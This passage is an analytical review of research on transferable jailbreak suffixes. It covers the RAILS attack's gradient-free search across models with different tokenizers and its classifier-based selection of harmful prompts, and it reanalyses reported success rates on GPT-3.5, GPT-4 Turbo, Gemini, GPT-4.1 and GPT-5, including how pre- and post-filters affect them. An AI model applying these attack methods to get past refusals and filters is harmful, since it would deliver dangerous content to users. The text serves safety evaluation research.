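Nurlanov and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison between one source model and a varied ensemble. Their attack, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), appeared in January 2026 and uses no gradients, so its source models can have different tokenizers. They ran it on four source models one at a time and on five combinations of them, always testing against the same three commercial targets, and concluded that optimizing across tokenizers is the key driver of transfer. Their results suggest that mixing unrelated models helps on some targets, but the number of tokenizers explains little of the pattern.

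### Scoring one string with several tokenizers

At each step, RAILS replaces tokens of the current suffix at random to produce a large batch of candidates, without shortlisting swaps as GCG does. Each source model's own tokenizer then splits the text of every candidate, so the same candidate might be 20 tokens for one model and 23 for another. These differences don't matter because each model's loss on the affirmative opening is a single number, and RAILS needs only the weighted sum of these losses to pick the best candidate.

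Choosing swaps at random worked nearly as well as GCG in a direct attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the same suffix length and number of evaluations, and one attempt per request, the bare search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, with a spread of 4 to 5 points for each. This fits the earlier evidence that GCG's gradient is only a rough guide.

RAILS also adds a stricter loss, which counts progress on later tokens only once the model's own top choices match the earlier ones. GCG's loss falls by 1.4 when the probability of the target opening's second token rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even if the model would still begin with an apology when generating freely.

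A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer, so RAILS records every candidate it scores. After the search, it takes some candidates with the lowest loss and others from scattered points in the search, has the source model answer each prompt in full, and keeps the prompts whose answers a classifier labels harmful.

Together, these additions raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 42% to 80%. The rate was 77% without the stricter loss and 78% with only one final attempt per request, so most of the gain probably came from the selection step, which has nothing to do with ensembles. *AmpleGCG* had already shown in 2024 that a search discards many suffixes that work, and GCG might have gained as much from the same selection.

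### Nine source sets and 41 requests

Nurlanov and colleagues took their test requests from HarmBench but used far fewer than its 200 standard ones. The GCG and GCG-T rates they quote for comparison match HarmBench's results on its 41 standard validation requests. Every rate in their own source-set table also corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 41, so one request changes a rate by 2.4 percentage points.

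The table below gives their transfer rates. The last column gives the total number of successes across the three targets, calculated from the rates, out of 123 attempts per source set. Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer, so they count as one.

| Source models | Tokenizers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Successes out of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 27 |
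| Qwen | 1 | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% | 42 |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% | 47 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% | 36 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 1 | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% | 48 |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% | 51 |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 2 | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% | 57 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% | 60 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 3 | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% | 51 |

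The three pairs are the most informative rows because they hold the number of source models constant. Llama 2 and Vicuna together had one more success than Llama 2 alone. Vicuna and Qwen together had nine more than Qwen, the better of the two, and Llama 2 and Qwen together had ten more than Llama 2. So adding a second model hardly helped unless it came from a different family, as the linear example from the image literature would predict. No earlier text experiment had varied the number of models and their families separately.

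The evidence is thin, however, because the table has one rate per cell and no spread between repeated searches, and the results of repeated GCG searches had differed widely in 2024. The benefit also depended on the target. Optimizing on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together beat the best single source by five requests on GPT-3.5 and eight on Gemini, but on GPT-4 Turbo it succeeded on one fewer request than optimizing on Llama 2 or Llama 3 alone.

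Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raises the number of tokenizers from two to three but lowers total successes from 60 to 51, whereas the total would be expected to rise if tokenizer diversity drove transfer. The new set also has no more successes than the pair of Vicuna and Qwen. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 was the better source model, since it also beat Llama 3 when each was used alone.

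### From 12.2% to 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo

Nurlanov and colleagues support their conclusion with the rise on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%, which they attribute to adding models with different tokenizers, such as Llama 3. Their detailed table shows that Llama 3 replaced Llama 2, so the number of source models stayed at three. The same replacement lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 from 82.9% to 61.0% and on Gemini from 51.2% to 41.5%.

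The two GPT-4 Turbo rates correspond to 5 and 9 successes out of 41. Their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with each result, are about 5% to 26% and 12% to 37%. The intervals overlap, so both source sets could have the same true rate.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is an insensitive test, because both sets were tested on the same requests. A more sensitive test looks only at the requests where their results differed. In the case most favorable to the claim, the Llama 3 set succeeded on the same five requests as the Llama 2 set and on four others. If the sets were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to favor either set, and all four would favor the same set one time in eight. That is too often to rule out chance, even before accounting for randomness in the suffix search.

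The tokenizers don't explain the rise well either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo use the same tokenizer, and Llama 3's vocabulary contains practically all of its tokens, compared with 14% for Llama 2's. A suffix built from shared tokens should then have worked better on both OpenAI models, but successes on GPT-3.5 fell by nine. The set also already included Qwen, whose vocabulary contains 99% of the same tokens, before Llama 3 was added.

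A second argument concerns how different tokenizers split the finished suffixes. Nurlanov and colleagues cut each suffix with six tokenizers and measured what share of one tokenizer's pieces also appeared in another's. The average was 84.0% for suffixes from several source models and 81.1% for those from one. They compare these figures with the 49.0% average overlap between whole vocabularies and infer that ensembles discover patterns that all the models share.

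The comparison with whole vocabularies isn't very informative. Vocabularies differ mostly in their rare entries, so any text made of common words and symbols will break into similar pieces. Suffixes from a single source model did so almost as often. About four-fifths of the 2.9-point difference comes from pairs of tokenizers that include Baichuan 2's, although Baichuan 2 was neither a source nor a target in the transfer tests. Among the other five tokenizers, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%.

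In the same paper, longer suffixes did better on the source model but worse on the commercial targets, which suggests overfitting. Although the search starts from random tokens, many finished suffixes contained recognizable fragments, most often formatting marks and instructions about how to answer. As with the partly readable suffixes of 2023, a mixed ensemble might favor such fragments because any chat model can interpret them. Nurlanov and colleagues did not compare how often the fragments occur in single-model and ensemble suffixes, and they leave open why some swaps generalize better than others.

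### RAILS beside GCG-T

The main comparison is between RAILS and HarmBench's GCG-T, whose four source models all shared a tokenizer. The RAILS rates on GPT-3.5 and Gemini come from the ensemble that includes Llama 2, while the rate on GPT-4 Turbo comes from a different ensemble, which includes Llama 3.

| Target | GCG-T | RAILS, as reported | Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
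| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5% | 22.0% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 12.5% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% |

An attacker would have to choose one ensemble without knowing which would work best on the target. With Llama 2 in the ensemble, RAILS did much better than GCG-T on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4 Turbo. With Llama 3, it did better on all three targets, but its lead was only 7.5 points on GPT-3.5 (about three requests) and 2.5 points on GPT-4 Turbo (about one request).

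The 39-point gap on Gemini is probably between two different models. Nurlanov and colleagues attacked Gemini 1.5 Pro but took the GCG-T rate from HarmBench, which had tested the earlier Gemini Pro behind built-in filters. The difference in models or filters could explain some or all of the gap.

RAILS also gets up to 20 tries per request, each with a selected prompt, and succeeds if any of them produces a harmful answer, while the GCG-T rate is an average over single attempts. If all requests were equally hard and the 20 tries were independent, RAILS would reach 82.9% with prompts that each worked only 8.5% of the time, and 22.0% with prompts that each worked 1.2% of the time. Real tries on the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate per prompt on GPT-3.5 lies somewhere between 8.5% and 82.9%. GCG-T's 53.5% falls inside that range, so the results don't show whether one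 RAILS suffix is better or worse than one GCG-T suffix.

On Llama 2, RAILS lost only 2 points when limited to one attempt, but its first prompt had already worked on that model during selection. The first prompt has not already worked on a commercial target, so extra attempts could matter much more there.

Using 20 prompts could also affect the comparison between source sets. An ensemble might produce prompts that differ more from one another, because their suffixes could satisfy different compromises between the source models. Together, those prompts could succeed on more requests even if no single prompt is better. Success rates for the first prompt alone would show whether individual prompts are also better.

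RAILS also searches for a new suffix for each request, whereas GCG-T has to find one that works on many. An ensemble across tokenizers could still be better than one within a family, but a fair test would run RAILS on GCG-T's four sources with the same number of tries. The closest available comparison is the pair of Llama 2 and Vicuna, which reached 70.7%, 12.2% and 34.1%. On GPT-3.5, that pair accounts for most of the lead over GCG-T, so the search, the selection and the extra tries probably contributed more than the extra tokenizer.

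All three targets were old when the paper appeared. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo date from November 2023, more than two years earlier.

### Ensemble suffixes on models of 2025

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested GCG-T on the newer OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, using HarmBench's 300 standard and contextual requests. They followed the benchmark's protocol, so the suffixes presumably came from its usual ensemble of Llama 2 and Vicuna models, which date from 2023. Their own attack, SRA+, uses Vicuna-7B to guide its search for a short, fluent addition that makes any answer with the intended meaning likely, instead of one fixed opening.

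| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 16.33% | 0.00% |
| GCG-T | 31.33% | 0.00% |
| PAIR | 41.00% | 0.00% |
| TAP | 43.33% | 0.00% |
| SRA+ | 46.67% | 18.67% |

In the PAIR and TAP attacks, a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language and uses the target's replies to improve it.

On GPT-4.1, the rates correspond to 49 successes for the plain requests and 94 with the suffix. The 95% intervals are about 13% to 21% and 26% to 37%, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain the increase. Suffixes optimized on old open models evidently still had some effect on a commercial model from 2025. HarmBench's rates for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, averaged over the same mix of requests, were 24.0% without the suffix and 25.2% with it. So newer models, at least up to GPT-4.1, were not uniformly harder to attack this way.

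GPT-5 gave no harmful answer in 300 requests, with or without the suffix. If the true rate were above 1%, a run of 300 failures would be unlikely. Single-source strings also almost never worked on GPT-5 in the 2026 prompt-injection test.

The zeros are weak evidence about ensembles, however, because every established attack in the comparison also scored zero, including PAIR and TAP, which had worked on more than 40% of requests to GPT-4.1. Only SRA+ had a substantial success rate, at 18.67%. Its search stops as soon as a candidate gets a harmful answer. If the answers it checked came from GPT-5 itself, the search used feedback from the target, and 18.67% is not strictly a transfer rate.

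Single-source suffixes have similarly low success rates on other models from 2025. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested GCG on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. (This is a different Lin from the 2025 paper on overfitting to source models.) They optimized prompts on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, and reused the successful ones on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GCG's success rate was 2.0% on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini.

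Much of this failure happened on the source model, Qwen3-8B, where GCG succeeded on only 21.3% of requests and so produced few working prompts to reuse. The rates fit 32 successes out of 150 on the source and 3 and 4 out of 150 on the targets. If those counts are right, about one in ten of the working prompts transferred to each target, which is still poor but about five times the headline rates.

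Readable prompts transferred to both targets, although the nonsense suffixes failed. Lin and colleagues' main attack, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, reached 64.0% on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini with prompts developed on the same source model.

The difference between the 2.0% and the 31.33% on GPT-4.1 can't be credited to the larger ensemble, because the targets, source models, requests and judges all differ. A controlled test would optimize one suffix on Qwen3-8B alone and another on Qwen3-8B plus several unrelated models, then send both to the same target.

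### A model's refusal and a filter's block

Lian and colleagues attribute their lower success rate against GPT-5 mainly to filters. They write that in many cases the model had begun a harmful answer when a separate detection layer intercepted it. As evidence, they print an error message from Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that hosts OpenAI's models. But the reason given in that message is "the prompt triggering" the content policy. Taken literally, this means that a filter blocked the input, so the model may never have received the request.

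*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, sorts defenses by when they act. *Pre-filters* screen the prompt before it reaches the model, and *post-filters* check the finished answer and can block or rewrite it.

A success rate measured on a hosted service depends on both and on the model's own refusals. In the invented example below, an experimenter sends 100 prompts with the same suffix to two services.

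| What happened to the prompt | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-filter blocked it | 60 | 0 |
| The model refused | 10 | 90 |
| The model complied, but a post-filter blocked the answer | 20 | 0 |
| The user received a harmful answer | 10 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 10% on both services, but service A's model complied with 30 of the 40 prompts it received, or 75%, while service B's model complied with 10 of 100. The suffix transferred well to the first model and poorly to the second. The 10% is the relevant figure for how much harm reaches users, but researchers testing whether source ensembles produce more general suffixes need the 75%, which they can calculate only by counting blocked prompts separately.

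Lian and colleagues give no such counts, so their zero for GCG-T on GPT-5 could come from either cause. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had the same filters with the same settings, the prompts behind the 94 successes on GPT-4.1 would also have passed the pre-filter for GPT-5, and its failure to answer them would be mostly due to its own refusals.

Pre-filters are a particular problem for suffix attacks because GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words. A filter that reads the whole prompt can recognize the request however well the suffix works on the model behind it. A filter for improbable text can also detect the suffix itself. One such filter held GCG to 14% of requests to Llama 2. RAILS still succeeded on 38% with that filter in place, compared with 80% to 90% without it. Nurlanov and colleagues did not test moderation services or other filters around a hosted model.

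Optimizing on more source models doesn't directly help a suffix get past a filter, because the summed loss has no term for the filter. A judge that relies on refusal phrases can also misclassify a block. The Azure message contains no apology, just a request to change the prompt and try again, so a judge using a phrase list written for chatbots could count it as a successful attack.
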